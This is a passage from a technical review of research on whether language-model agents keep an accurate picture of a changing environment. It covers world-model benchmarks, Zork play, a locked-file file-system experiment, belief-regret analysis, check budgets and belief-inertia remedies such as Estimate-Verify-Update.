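| Qwen2.5-7B, trained | 99.87 | 98.60 | 70.60 | 79.05 |

The untrained models probably predicted the state more accurately than their scores suggest. An exact match requires the environment's own wording, and three examples can teach a model that wording but hardly all the environment's rules. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge the problem for TextWorld, where several sentences can describe the same state.

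Another condition on the near-perfect scores is that, in ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, the models received a full description of the starting state, which can include things such as the contents of closed drawers. The experiment shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can learn how a simulated household works, but an agent that has to find out what is in the drawers has a harder task.

Model size mattered less than the kind of environment. In ALFWorld, ScienceWorld and TextWorld, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned most of the rules, and larger ones gained little. In WebShop and a collection of software tools, where responses vary much more, accuracy kept rising with model size. To cover such variety, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) uses the same kind of training in seven domains, including web pages, phones and desktop operating systems.

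### Whether predictions last for a whole run

Li, Wang and colleagues went beyond single steps. They let an agent act inside the trained world model, which invented every observation, and then replayed the agent's actions in the real environment. Their consistency ratio is

$$\text{CR} = \frac{\text{success rate on replay}}{\text{success rate when acting in the real environment}}$$

With the Qwen world model, the ratio averaged 0.96 in ALFWorld, 0.91 in ScienceWorld and 0.92 in TextWorld, but 0.67 in WebShop, where a world model cannot predict which products a search will return. When the researchers started the runs with real search results, the ratio for the agent GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to almost 1.

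The ratio of replay success to real success can be high despite a serious mismatch, because it compares success rates rather than states. As an agent in ScienceWorld, GPT-4-turbo succeeded in 36.8% of tasks in the real environment, 50.0% inside the world model and 36.6% on replay. The ratio is 0.99, yet more than a quarter of the successes inside the world model failed on replay. In TextWorld, GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time inside the world model and 69.4% of the time on replay. In each failed replay, the world model had predicted a success that the same actions did not produce in the real game.

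Weaker agents generally had lower ratios. The training runs came from GPT-4o, and Li, Wang and colleagues think weaker agents took actions that are rare in those runs. In ScienceWorld, a world model trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs had a ratio of 0.49 with GPT-4o-mini. Training on the same number of runs from four different agents gave a ratio of 0.81. GPT-4o-mini seldom succeeded in either case, so both ratios are based on few successes. The explanation is still plausible, and if it is right, predictions are least reliable just after an agent has done something unusual.

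A world model can still help before an irreversible step. In WebShop, checking out ends the task, so the researchers had agents simulate the checkout first and go ahead only if the simulation predicted success. With up to two checks, GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% to 33.3%, but GPT-5's rose only from 51.0% to 53.3%. More checks did not reliably help.

Models without such training make mistakes much sooner. *CTE-Bench* (2026) had four models predict software's responses to 40 calls in a row, showing them their own earlier predictions instead of the real responses. In the median scenario, the first wrong response came at the second or third call. Only DeepSeek V4-Flash ever predicted all 40 responses correctly, in 1.2% of scenarios. Its accuracy on individual calls fell from 66.9% over the first ten to 53.6% over the last twenty. An agent would have an advantage over these models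 because it receives the real response after every call and can correct its picture of the environment.

*GlobeBench* (2026) keeps errors from accumulating by testing one transition after a fixed history. It has 1,632 items from five domains, with correct answers supplied by programs that ran the actions. The best of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved only 49.57% of the items, and every model failed the same 631. Models did worst when an action affected other objects that depended on its target, or when the answer required information from more than 40 turns earlier.

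These scores are not comparable with GPT-4's 59.9%, because the items are different and one wrong value in the next state makes the whole answer wrong. *GlobeBench* also notes that the items with long distances or wide effects mostly come from particular families of tasks, so something else about those tasks may make the items hard. But the difficulty with dependent objects resembles GPT-4's difficulty with the cup in the sink, and much stronger models evidently still have it.

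### A correct update to the wrong command

A wrong state late in a run doesn't prove that the model updated the state incorrectly. In *Debugging Code World Models*, Rahmani (2026) studied a model trained on records of running Python programs. It simulates a program by writing the next line, then the values of the variables, and repeating.

In one of his examples, the variables `a`, `b` and `c` start as 6, 6 and 8. The model correctly wrote that the first line, `a, b, c = b, c, a`, changes them to 6, 8 and 6. The next line in the program was `a, b, c = b, a, c`, which gives 8, 6 and 6. The model instead wrote `a, b, c = c, a, b`, which was not in the program, and correctly worked out that it gives 6, 6 and 8.

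Rahmani then used longer programs that shuffle five variables up to 128 times. The model's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 shuffles. But when he inserted the correct line at every step and let the model write only the values, it still got the final state right 90% of the time after 128 shuffles, which requires about 99.9% accuracy per update. The model therefore struggled mainly with copying the next command, rather than applying it. The lines look very similar, so the model may have lost its place among them, as Dai and Fan suggest happens when models count identical symbols. Rahmani did not test this explanation.

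The result is encouraging for agents in one respect, because an agent's history already contains the commands that ran, so it doesn't have to reproduce them. But the model in this experiment could also see the complete state after every line, which a shell does not provide. Writing out the state also takes space, and on one set of short programs, 4.1% of the simulations ran out of space before they finished.

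The model had a separate weakness with text values. It was right in all 70 cases that nested five functions changing numbers, lists and other non-text values. When the functions changed text, such as by cutting or joining strings, it was right 75% of the time with two functions and 25% with five. It had averaged 95.3% on the same text functions one at a time, so it would have scored about 79% with five if the errors were independent. Rahmani attributes the drop to tokens. The same characters can form different tokens depending on their neighbours, so the model can fail to find "-." inside "a-.-.b". He did not test file names or paths, which are also text.

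### A wrong rule about the fridge

An agent can know the current state exactly and still mispredict the next one because it is wrong about how the environment responds. *EvoBelief* records such a case in ALFWorld, where the agent had to put a cool mug in a cabinet. It was holding the mug at a countertop, across the kitchen from the fridge.

The ordinary version of the agent, using Claude Haiku 4.5, predicted that the command to cool the mug with the fridge would work from where it stood. The environment returned "Nothing happens." The agent never recovered and ran out of moves after 50 decisions. It was wrong about the conditions for cooling, but it could have made the same prediction while knowing where the mug, the fridge and the agent itself were.

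The full system had learned those conditions at least two tasks earlier. It formed the rule from cooling bread that an object becomes cool only if the agent is holding it and standing at the open fridge, and confirmed the rule with lettuce. The system therefore predicted that the command would have no effect, moved to the fridge first and finished in ten decisions.

The average results are consistent with this single case. Across 134 tasks, learned rules and the experiments that support them raised the success rate from 42.5% to 66.4% with Claude Haiku 4.5, and from 44.8% to 76.1% with GPT-5.4. When the agents with and without the rules both had a record of past transitions, the gains were smaller, at 11 and 22 percentage points. The record evidently provided some of the same information as the rules.

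The rules of an environment can also change without notice. *EvoBelief* tested this in a small grid world by switching which key opened a door after 20 of 40 episodes. Two versions of the world also had other unexpected rules. In those versions, the agent without learned rules almost never succeeded, while the full system succeeded in 62% and 78% of episodes before the switch and 95% and 82% after it. When the old rule began to fail, the system withdrew it and ran new experiments. On new random layouts, the full system solved 69.6% of episodes, compared with 1.3% for the agent without learned rules. With either the experiments or the learned rules removed, the system did no better than the model's original assumptions allowed.

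### Reading and playing Zork

Zork, an adventure game from 1977, is a harder environment because people wrote it for other people to enjoy. The player explores a house and the caves below it and brings treasures back to a trophy case. In *Can Large Language Models Play Text Games Well?*, Tsai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT read 70 steps of a correct solution and then asked it about the map. They asked where the player would end up after following a given route from a given place, and how to get from one place to another.

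| Question | Moves | Route in the text | Same route reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does this route lead? | 1 | 75.0% | 29.1% |
| Where does this route lead? | 2 | 50.0% | 10.0% |
| How do I get there? | 1 | 65.6% | 45.0% |
| How do I get there? | 2 | 38.7% | 3.8% |

Tsai and colleagues conclude that ChatGPT memorised the text and had not learned a model of the world. The drop on two-move routes that were in the text is fair evidence that ChatGPT had a poor map of the game. The reversed routes are harder to interpret because passages in Zork can curve, so going south doesn't always undo going north. The questions also test knowledge of a fixed layout, not of a changing state, and ChatGPT in 2023 was far weaker than current models.

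Later models play simple games well but play Zork badly. *TALES* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 122 games from five collections. The best average scores on the four computer-generated collections were between 82% and 100%. On the 54 games written for people, including Zork, the best average score was 13.4%. The agents had only 100 moves, which is enough to earn 57% of the points in those games, so the limit explains only part of the low score.

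In *Playing With AI*, Gerrits (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3 play Zork for up to 500 moves. None scored more than about 75 of the game's 350 points. Neither a detailed manual nor extended thinking made a clear difference, though with five runs per setting the study could have missed a moderate effect. The study also had no human players for comparison, and none of these models is among the latest.

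### Which failures are tracking failures

These scores are weak evidence of belief drift unless we know why the agents failed. An agent may be wrong about the current state, which is a tracking failure, or it may know the relevant facts but choose badly, which is a planning failure. The fridge case is neither, because the agent had a wrong rule about what an action does. The table sorts the errors that the three studies describe. The last column is an interpretation, because the studies did not classify errors this way.

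| Error | Source | Likely kind |
|---|---|---|
| A badly phrased command fails to pick up an object, and the agent leaves the room without it | Cui and colleagues | Tracking, if the agent believed it had the object |
| In later steps, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning uses outdated facts about the game | Cui and colleagues | Tracking |
| ChatGPT returns to a mailbox that it has already opened and tries to open it again | Gerrits | Probably tracking |
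| An agent in ALFWorld tries to pick up a second object, though it can hold only one | Cui and colleagues | Wrong rule |
| ChatGPT climbs down a cliff and proposes to climb straight back up | Tsai and colleagues | Planning |
| Claude drops its lantern to mark its path in a maze and later enters a dark area without it | Gerrits | Probably planning |

Written reasoning can help to tell these apart. In one of Gerrits's runs, Claude Opus 4.5 dropped everything but a sword and a lantern so that it could climb a chimney. It then went to the trophy case, correctly noted that it had only the sword to deposit, and decided to go back for the treasures through a trap door. Its picture of what it carried was accurate enough, but the plan was bad because the chimney was the only way back it had found, and it could not climb it with the treasures. The trap door also slammed shut behind it, as it had before.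 The agent may have wrongly predicted that the door would stay open, or it may not have considered whether it would.

An agent's actions alone are weaker evidence of what it believes. An agent that reopens the mailbox may believe it is still closed, or it may not know what else to try. Cui and colleagues also describe errors with more than one possible explanation. For example, an agent that doesn't realise it failed to pick something up may have misread the game's reply, or may not have learned how the game works.

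A simpler game in *TALES* shows that some agents have trouble even when there is nothing to plan. The prompt lists all the commands, and the agent only has to repeat them in order, one per turn. Models' scores on this game correlated with their scores on the other games (a correlation of 0.83). The game requires keeping one's place in a list, which is similar to what Rahmani's model failed to do. But the correlation doesn't show that losing one's place causes the failures in Zork, since stronger models may be better at both games.

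Planning seems to be the larger problem for agents that operate computers. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of text world models, cites experiments in which models identified the next state fairly reliably but did much worse at planning a whole procedure. It is still unclear whether planning or state tracking is the larger problem in games. Researchers could find out by stopping a game just before an error, asking the model about the objects involved and comparing its answers with the engine's record. They could also give the agent the true state before every move. Any rise in its score would show how many points it had been losing to tracking errors.

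## A file-system agent checked against the true state at every step

Mouseli and Moayedi made both comparisons in a small simulated file system instead of a game. Their program records the actual state after every command, so they could check the agent's answers against it and also give the agent the correct state just before it acted.

The file system has two folders, `/logs` and `/archive`, and contains three logs and a report. Each file is locked or unlocked. The agent has to move every unlocked log from `/logs` to `/archive`, never touch a locked file, and leave `report.txt` locked at the end. It issues one command per turn for at most eight turns. The command `stat` shows whether a file is locked, but uses a turn.

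The first message lists whether each file is locked. The background job toggles a lock after the second, fourth and sixth commands, and its notice includes the file's name but not the lock's new state. All earlier commands and observations stay in the prompt.

### One history worked by hand

The table shows an episode in which Qwen3-8B acted without written reasoning. `alpha.log` starts unlocked and `report.txt` starts locked. Both are already in the archive, and the background job never toggles them. The last two columns give the actual state of the other two logs.

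| Command | Text returned | `beta.log` | `gamma.log` |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | the lock on every file | locked | locked |
| `cd /logs` | now in /logs | locked | locked |
| `ls` | beta.log, gamma.log; job toggled gamma.log | locked | **unlocked** |
| `stat gamma.log` | unlocked | locked | unlocked |
| `mv gamma.log` | moved; job toggled beta.log | **unlocked** | unlocked |
| `stat beta.log` | unlocked | unlocked | unlocked |
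| `mv beta.log` | moved; job toggled beta.log | **locked** | unlocked |
| `stat beta.log` | locked | locked | unlocked |
| `done` | | locked | unlocked |

The agent completed the task, but it used three of its eight turns to look up values it could have worked out, and the last lookup was for a file it had already archived. An agent that still relied on the opening message would have left both logs where they were. If `gamma.log` had started unlocked, the same mistake would have led that agent to try to move a locked file.

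### Reasoning now and reasoning kept

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B can run with or without written reasoning, using the same weights. Mouseli and Moayedi also varied how much of the model's own earlier text stayed in the prompt. In the first setting, they kept only its commands. In the second, they also kept the short replies around the commands, which often contain a note such as "beta.log is unlocked". In the third, they kept the full reasoning as well.

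The table counts attempts to move or delete a file that is still in `/logs`, and gives the share aimed at locked files. The file system refuses commands to move or delete locked files, so they do no damage, but they break the agent's instructions. A run succeeds if `report.txt` ends up locked, no unlocked log remains in `/logs`, and the agent has not deleted any file or touched a locked one.

| Model and turns | Reasons before acting | Kept from earlier turns | Attempts at locked files | Successful runs |
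|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 8 turns | no | commands | 130 of 570 (22.8%) | 44% |
| | yes | commands | 14 of 737 (1.9%) | 76% |
| | yes | commands, replies | 17 of 740 (2.3%) | 74% |
| | yes | commands, replies, reasoning | 10 of 696 (1.4%) | 76% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 8 turns | no | commands | 72 of 474 (15.2%) | 35% |
| | yes | commands | 20 of 415 (4.8%) | 53% |
| | yes | commands, replies | 14 of 382 (3.7%) | 53% |
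| | yes | commands, replies, reasoning | 13 of 379 (3.4%) | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, 16 turns | no | commands | 163 of 571 (28.5%) | 40% |
| | yes | commands | 25 of 547 (4.6%) | 67% |
| | yes | commands, replies | 27 of 557 (4.8%) | 67% |
| | yes | commands, replies, reasoning | 9 of 518 (1.7%) | 75% |

Reasoning before each command accounts for nearly all of the improvement in the short runs, even when the program deletes that reasoning before the next turn. The agents did not improve by avoiding the task. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B archived about 1.4 logs per run, compared with 0.8 without it, and used `stat` about half as often.

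In the runs with sixteen turns and seven toggles, keeping the old reasoning lowered the rate by a further 2.8 percentage points (95% interval 0.6 to 5.1). Keeping only the replies did not help. Qwen3-8B also wrote less when its earlier reasoning was in the prompt, averaging about 3,600 characters per turn in the short runs, compared with about 8,300 without it.

The format of the history can undo some of this benefit. When Mouseli and Moayedi gave Qwen3-8B a plain-text transcript that showed only its earlier commands, the model mostly imitated them. It wrote fewer than 20 characters of reasoning in 87% of turns, and 17.7% of its attempts were at locked files. When the transcript also included its earlier reasoning, the model kept reasoning, and 7.6% of its attempts were at locked files.

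### Most of the errors did not involve a changed lock

Most of the drop from 22.8% to about 2% came from the agent making fewer attempts to move files already reported as locked, rather than from better state tracking. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B made 130 attempts to move locked files, 112 of them involving logs. In 106 of those 112, the environment had last reported the file as "locked" and no toggle had followed, so the agent did not need to work out the file's state.

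Agents without reasoning seldom had to infer that a lock had changed, because they usually looked it up. In 210 of Qwen3-8B's 245 attempts at files that the job had toggled, the agent had since checked or set the lock. With reasoning, errors at files that still had their original lock almost disappeared, and those that remained were at files that had been toggled at least once.

No agent in the main runs broke the rule before the first toggle, even though some files were locked from the start. Mouseli and Moayedi suggest that the notices may disrupt how the model uses facts that have not changed, but they did not test this. The prompt also contains more commands as a run goes on, so the toggles may not be the cause.

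### After a toggle

To isolate the errors that do involve a changed lock, Mouseli and Moayedi used saved histories to examine single decisions. They first used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to score the log-odds of the model's answers about the locks. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen locked file gets higher log-odds than a randomly chosen unlocked one. It is 1 for a perfect readout, 0.5 for guessing, and 0 for a readout that always ranks unlocked files above locked ones.

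| Last value given by the environment | Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | Qwen3-8B, reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Still current (no toggle since) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Outdated (odd number of toggles since) | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Qwen3-8B's score of 0.28 is worse than guessing, which means its answers tended to repeat the outdated value. Qwen3.5-9B's answers were close to guesswork. An average over all files would have hidden this, because most files in the sample had not changed since the environment last gave their value.

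The commands followed the same pattern. The test used 122 pairs of histories that differed only in the opening value of one log, which the job then toggled once. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 pairs when the toggle had left it locked and in 4 when the toggle had left it unlocked. With reasoning, it moved the file in 4 pairs when it was locked and 37 when it was unlocked. This is good evidence that written reasoning helps this model apply a change.

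Reasoning made Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, more cautious but no better at recognising which files it could move. In 303 pairs, its moves of files that were now locked fell from 98 to 7 with reasoning, but its moves of files that were now unlocked stayed about the same, at 13 and 12. This may be partly because its reasoning on the saved histories was much shorter, with a median of 162 tokens against 1,717 for Qwen3-8B.

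### Notes that have gone out of date

Keeping its earlier replies can help an agent that does not reason. On 400 saved decisions, keeping them reduced attempts to move locked files from 21 to 6 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B. At least for Qwen3.5-9B, part of the reduction came from moving fewer files overall, as its safe moves also fell from 40 to 27.

However, a note can mislead the agent once the state it describes has changed. For each model, Mouseli and Moayedi took 75 decisions at which the agent's last note correctly described a log as unlocked, then added a notice that the job had toggled the lock. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of the 75 cases with its notes in the prompt and in 10 without them. Qwen3.5-9B moved it in 17 cases with its notes.

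They also tested the reverse case, where a toggle unlocks a file that the note describes as locked. Across both cases, they measured how much the notice changed the agent's choice to move the file, counting changes in the right direction as positive. On a scale from −1 to 1, the average change without reasoning was 0.07 for Qwen3-8B and 0.11 for Qwen3.5-9B. Reasoning raised it to 0.33 and 0.31.

Reasoning did not remove the problem. Qwen3-8B still moved the newly locked file in 21 of the 75 cases, and in all 21 the job had toggled that file before. The researchers suspected that the model mistook the new notice for the old one. They labelled each notice with a number, such as "Event after command 4", and told the model that each notice was a separate event. In a rerun, these changes halved the wrong moves, from 26 to 13. The labels made no clear difference without reasoning, and little difference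 for Qwen3.5-9B in either mode. Losing one's place among near-identical entries also seems to explain errors in counting and in simulating programs.

### What the reasoning has to contain

If reasoning helps only by working out which files are locked, a correct list of those files should help just as much. Mouseli and Moayedi had each model complete 400 saved prompts with different text placed just before the command. The table shows the attempts at locked files. These rates can't be compared with those from the full runs, because the prompts all come from the third turn or later and the models always chose the most likely next token.

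| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 of 43 (49%) | 21 of 52 (40%) |
| A row of dots as long as the model's reasoning | 27 of 58 (47%) | 21 of 53 (40%) |
| Reasoning from a different episode | 23 of 28 (82%) | 10 of 25 (40%) |
| Accurate table of locks and locations | 32 of 101 (32%) | 20 of 128 (16%) |
| The model's own reasoning | 3 of 52 (6%) | 2 of 46 (4%) |

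The accurate table lowered the share of attempts aimed at locked files, but not the number of such attempts. With the table, Qwen3-8B checked files with `stat` only 18 times instead of 155, and used `mv` 148 times instead of 79. The dots had almost no effect, so the extra computation from a longer text does not explain the benefit of reasoning.

The researchers then swapped the reasoning between two histories that differed only in whether one log file was locked. Qwen3-8B never moved the locked file after the reasoning written for the locked version, but after the reasoning written for the unlocked version, it did so in 43 of 114 pairs, almost as often as when the file really was unlocked (45 pairs). Qwen3.5-9B moved the locked file after the swapped reasoning in 41 of 104 pairs. Both models had the correct history in the prompt, but the reasoning influenced their commands much more.

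This also held after a toggle for Qwen3-8B, which moved the locked file in 39 of 122 pairs with the wrong reasoning and in 4 with its own. For Qwen3.5-9B, exchanging the reasoning after a toggle made little difference (12 of 303 pairs with the wrong reasoning, 7 with its own), as one would expect if its reasoning rarely led it to move the toggled file.

Changing only the words "locked" and "unlocked" in finished reasoning had almost no effect on whether the agent moved the file. One edited text listed `alpha.log` as unlocked but still ended with advice not to touch it, and the agent left the file alone. The agent's command seems to depend more on the plan at the end of the reasoning than on the facts listed in it. That would also explain why the accurate table, which contains the facts but no plan, had little effect.

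### From 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Mouseli and Moayedi repeated the eight-turn test with other sizes of Qwen3. Reasoning reduced the share of attempts at locked files at every size:

| Parameters | Reduction (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 26.4 | 10.2 to 42.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 15.7 | 7.8 to 24.0 |
| 4 billion | 20.3 | 15.4 to 25.3 |
| 8 billion | 20.5 | 17.0 to 24.1 |
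| 14 billion | 11.5 | 7.8 to 15.3 |

Without reasoning, the models improved gradually with size, but with reasoning, most of the improvement came between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. Reasoning helped less at 14 billion, partly because that model made fewer errors without it. The smallest model made few attempts of any kind, and reasoning did not raise its success rate.

These are small models from one developer, and the results may not carry over to the much larger ones behind commercial agents. A real project also has far more than four files. For long tasks, the most important difference is probably that the prompt here always contained the complete history. An agent whose program cuts or summarises old observations may have only its earlier notes to work from, so keeping those notes could matter much more than it did here.

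### Separating the belief from the choice

Okcu and colleagues tried to measure how much of the loss from an agent's poor choices comes from failing to act on what it believes. They used 200 runs of gpt-oss-20b in their grid world, which contained 3,194 decisions. For each decision, they recorded the move the model chose immediately and the move it chose after reasoning.

Their probes assign a probability to each possible position and to whether the agent has the key and whether the door is open. The values come from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a set of values that would make the observed choices sensible. They then calculated the expected regret of a move, meaning how much value it loses on average compared with the best move in each state the agent might be in. If *V(s, a)* is the value of the state that action *a* leads to from state *s*, and the average 𝔼 is over the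 estimated belief, the regret splits into two parts:

$$R = \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(s,a')] - \mathbb{E}[V(s,a)]$$

$$I = \mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} V(s,a')\big] - \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}[V(s,a')]$$

*R* is the belief-action gap, the value lost by not choosing the best move given the belief. *I* is the value of knowing the state for certain before choosing. Suppose an agent believes the goal has a 60% chance of being on its left and a 40% chance of being on its right. A step towards the goal is worth 1 and a step away is worth 0. If the agent goes right, its expected regret is 0.6. Going left is worth 0.6 on average and going right is worth 0.4, so *R* is 0.2. The remaining 0.4 is *I*, because even the best guess would be wrong 40% of the time.

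| | All decisions, before reasoning | After | States not used to train the probes, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected regret | 0.681 | 0.582 | 0.700 | 0.670 |
| Belief-action gap, *R* | 0.467 | 0.268 | 0.316 | 0.199 |
| Value of certainty, *I* | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.384 | 0.472 |

After reasoning, the agent's moves fitted its estimated belief better, although that belief had become less certain. The effect was in the same direction as in the file experiment, where reasoning eliminated most moves of files that the agent had enough information to know were locked.

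The exact numbers are less reliable. The estimated values predicted only 29.2% of the moves chosen before reasoning and 45.2% of those chosen after it, while random guessing among four moves would get 25% right. The researchers also fitted the values separately for the two conditions, so regret may be on a different scale in each. The share of regret due to *R* doesn't depend on the scale, and it fell from 69% to 46% over all decisions.

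The increase in *I* may come more from the probes than from the agent. The probes identified the exact position in 34.8% of new states before reasoning and 13.1% after it. But the agent did not move while it reasoned, and its prompt contained the whole grid. By the end of the reasoning, the activations may hold more information about the chosen move and less about the position.

Okcu and colleagues also stopped the model's reasoning at many points and asked for a move and six reports about the current state. The preferred move changed 682 times, but any of the reports changed from wrong to right or the reverse in only 14 of those cases. All six reports stayed correct in 66 of the 161 changes from a good move to a bad one. When the researchers attached reasoning from another decision to a prompt, the model gave that decision's move a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 and its own original move 0.13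 to 0.17. Mouseli and Moayedi found much the same result when they exchanged reasoning between histories.

None of this measures belief drift, because the agent received the full grid at every step and no history, so it could not carry over an old belief. The split would also miss a confident false belief, because it averages over the estimated belief and never uses the actual state. In the three-file example, the agent is certain that the report holds version 3, so deleting the draft is sensible given that belief. Both *R* and *I* would be zero, even though the deletion would lose the text.

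### Changes without a notice, and the price of checking

The file agent learned of every toggle, so careful reasoning could replace most of its lookups. In *Ask the World Before Acting*, Song and Cai (2026) studied how an agent should use a limited number of checks when it isn't notified of outside changes. Their agent, based on GPT-4o mini, keeps a table of beliefs, such as where an object is or whether a tool is active. A check returns the true value of one entry and corrects the table, but it uses a step that could have advanced the task. The agent may use at most a quarter of its steps for checks.

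The experiments use three environments, one with tools that depend on each other, one with objects in rooms, and one with a map whose routes open and close. Outside changes occur in each at an average rate of 0.02, 0.10 or 0.30. If that rate is the chance that an entry changes in a given step, 82%, 35% and 3% of entries would remain unchanged after ten steps. The main comparisons all use the middle rate, so they do not show how measured drift grows as the environment changes faster.

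At that rate, most of the table was wrong by the end of a run, even with checks. Song and Cai compared checking at regular intervals with a rule that scores each entry and checks the highest. The score adds the entry's importance to the task, its role in the next planned action, the model's estimate of the time since the last check, and the model's stated uncertainty.

| Environment | Entries correct at the end, regular checks | Scored checks | Gain in points (95% interval) |
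|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | 31.3% | 43.1% | 11.8 (10.8 to 12.8) |
| Rooms and map | 30.3% | 34.1% | 3.8 (3.3 to 4.3) |
| All | 30.6% | 37.1% | 6.5 (5.9 to 7.0) |

In the rooms and map environments, 73.5% of the scored checks corrected a wrong entry, compared with 55.0% of random checks. Each check took one step, and the correction may not last because the entry can change again. In those environments, accuracy also fell below 60% an average of 2.4 steps before the agent's actions began to fail at a similar rate, so a check in that short period could still prevent a failure.

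The larger gain with tools is harder to interpret. In an appendix, Song and Cai report that none of the scored checks in that environment corrected a wrong entry. They attribute this to limitations of the scoring and to entries that had no value. With regular checks, accuracy in that environment fell below 60% after 1.7 steps on average. Outside changes at the middle rate would leave about 81% of an initially correct table intact after two steps, so something else must have caused most of the early loss.

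It is also unclear how much the checks helped compared with no checks. In the rooms and map environments, agents that never checked reached 35% or higher in the paper's comparison, slightly above the 34.1% for scored checks. Neighbouring rows also give different scores for the same method, so the comparison is not reliable evidence for or against the checks.

More accurate beliefs sometimes came with fewer finished tasks. When the agent had tools, leaving the model's stated uncertainty out of the score raised the share of correct entries from 43.1% to 48.8% but lowered task success from 20.5% to 8.2%. The agent needed about nine successful tool calls in a row to finish a task, and checks used up the steps it needed for those calls.

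The model's stated confidence was a poor guide to its errors. It expressed high confidence in 94% of its wrong entries, so checking only entries with low stated confidence could have found at most 6% of the errors.

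## When an observation contradicts the belief and the belief stays

A check is useful only if its result changes what the agent believes. In Song and Cai's experiments, each check corrected an entry in the agent's table. An ordinary agent has no such table and has to take in the result by reading it. Sometimes the text contradicts its belief and it continues as before.

An agent may keep a belief that an observation contradicts for several reasons. It may have formed an expectation when it acted, and the expectation may outweigh the observation. It may be copying older text, such as a command that worked a few turns ago. Or it may have trouble telling which of several statements about the same thing is the latest. The remedy depends on the cause. Comparing each result with a stated expectation would help with the first problem, but clearer dates or labels would help more with the last.

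### A knife on the table

An agent in ALFWorld needs a knife and goes to a table. The environment's description of the table includes a knife, but the agent reasons that it still has to find one and searches elsewhere. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of oversight as the main failure in unsuccessful ALFWorld runs.

To measure the belief behind it, they ask a yes-or-no question about the missed fact, take the log-odds of "yes" against "no", and subtract the log-odds for the same question with no history in the prompt. They reverse the sign if the true answer is "no", so a positive value always means a correct belief.

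Suppose the true answer is "yes", and the model's log-odds of "yes" are 2.5 with no history and 1 after the history. The method subtracts the first from the second to get −1.5, and counts this as a wrong belief even though the model would still answer "yes". A small negative value therefore doesn't always mean a wrong answer. The method seems sound in general, since in 100 sampled cases its readings matched the agent's next written thought 96% of the time when the thought implied "no" and 92% of the time when it implied "yes".

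This measure revealed belief inertia in ALFWorld. In 100 selected cases, the agent's belief was wrong before the observation arrived and stayed wrong afterwards. The pattern was the same for agents trained by imitating expert runs and agents trained by reinforcement learning.

The reading taken after the observation is weak evidence. Wang and colleagues chose these cases because the agent's next thought was wrong, and their readings usually match the next thought, so this reading was almost certain to show a wrong belief. The reading taken before the observation is more informative because the selection affected it less directly. It suggests that the agent had already settled on an answer when the evidence arrived. But Wang and colleagues don't compare these cases with ones in which the agent did take in the observation. If the belief was just as wrong before the observation in those cases,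 a wrong expectation can't explain the difference. The earlier reading also may not show a mistake, since "no" is a reasonable answer about a knife that the agent hasn't seen yet.

The length of the history does not seem to be the cause. When Wang and colleagues kept only the last two turns, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia. This is also evidence against the idea that the agent is copying from the distant past, although its own latest thought and command may still influence it.

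### Supplying the true state

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the false belief caused the bad decisions. In the same cases, they added a description of the true state to the end of the history. The measured belief became correct, and success rates rose markedly for both kinds of agent. They conclude that failing to update beliefs was the main bottleneck and that the agents could reason well enough when given the true state.

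The experiment shows that the agents could use the missing fact. It is weaker evidence about why they had missed it, because the added text directly answers the experimenters' question and tells the agent what it needs to know for its next action. That text would help just as much if the agent had no expectation about the knife and had only overlooked it in a list of objects. Repeating the observation in its original words, in the same place, would be a better control.

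The agents may also be unusual. Wang and colleagues trained models with only 1.7 and 3 billion parameters to imitate expert ALFWorld runs that averaged about eight turns. Short, successful runs probably contain few surprises, so a model trained on them may learn to continue with the usual plan whatever it observes. A larger model without this training might behave differently.

### Estimate, verify, update

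The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update (EVU), makes the agent write three short texts before each action: what it expected its last action to do, how that compares with the observation, and a revised summary of the current state. In the three-file example, the agent would write that it expected version 3 in `report.txt`, that `cat` printed version 2, and that the first copy must have failed. The summary replaces most of the history in the next prompt.

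The paper's formula for the estimate takes the observation as an input, and the prompt shows the agent the result before asking what it expected. The estimate is therefore not a true prediction, because the model can adjust its stated expectation to fit the result. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* avoids this by logging the prediction before the action.

The table gives success rates in percent, without and with EVU. ALFWorld has separate test sets for scenarios that were and were not part of training.

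| Agent | ALFWorld, seen | ALFWorld, unseen | ScienceWorld, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, no reasoning | 50.7 → 55.0 | 42.3 → 47.6 | 46.0 → 52.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, ReAct | 55.7 → 56.4 | 47.6 → 49.8 | 57.8 → 60.9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, imitation | 37.1 → 41.4 | 20.1 → 33.6 | 11.2 → 24.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, imitation | 65.7 → 70.0 | 50.7 → 56.7 | 13.7 → 45.3 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, reinforcement learning | 83.6 → 85.7 | 70.8 → 79.1 | 52.8 → 70.8 |

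The small trained models gained most, especially in ScienceWorld. DeepSeek V3.2 with ReAct prompting, which already reasons before every action, gained 0.7 points on ALFWorld's 140 seen tasks and 2.2 points on its 134 unseen tasks, or one more task and about three more. Either the larger model has less belief inertia to correct, or its ordinary reasoning already includes much of what EVU requires.

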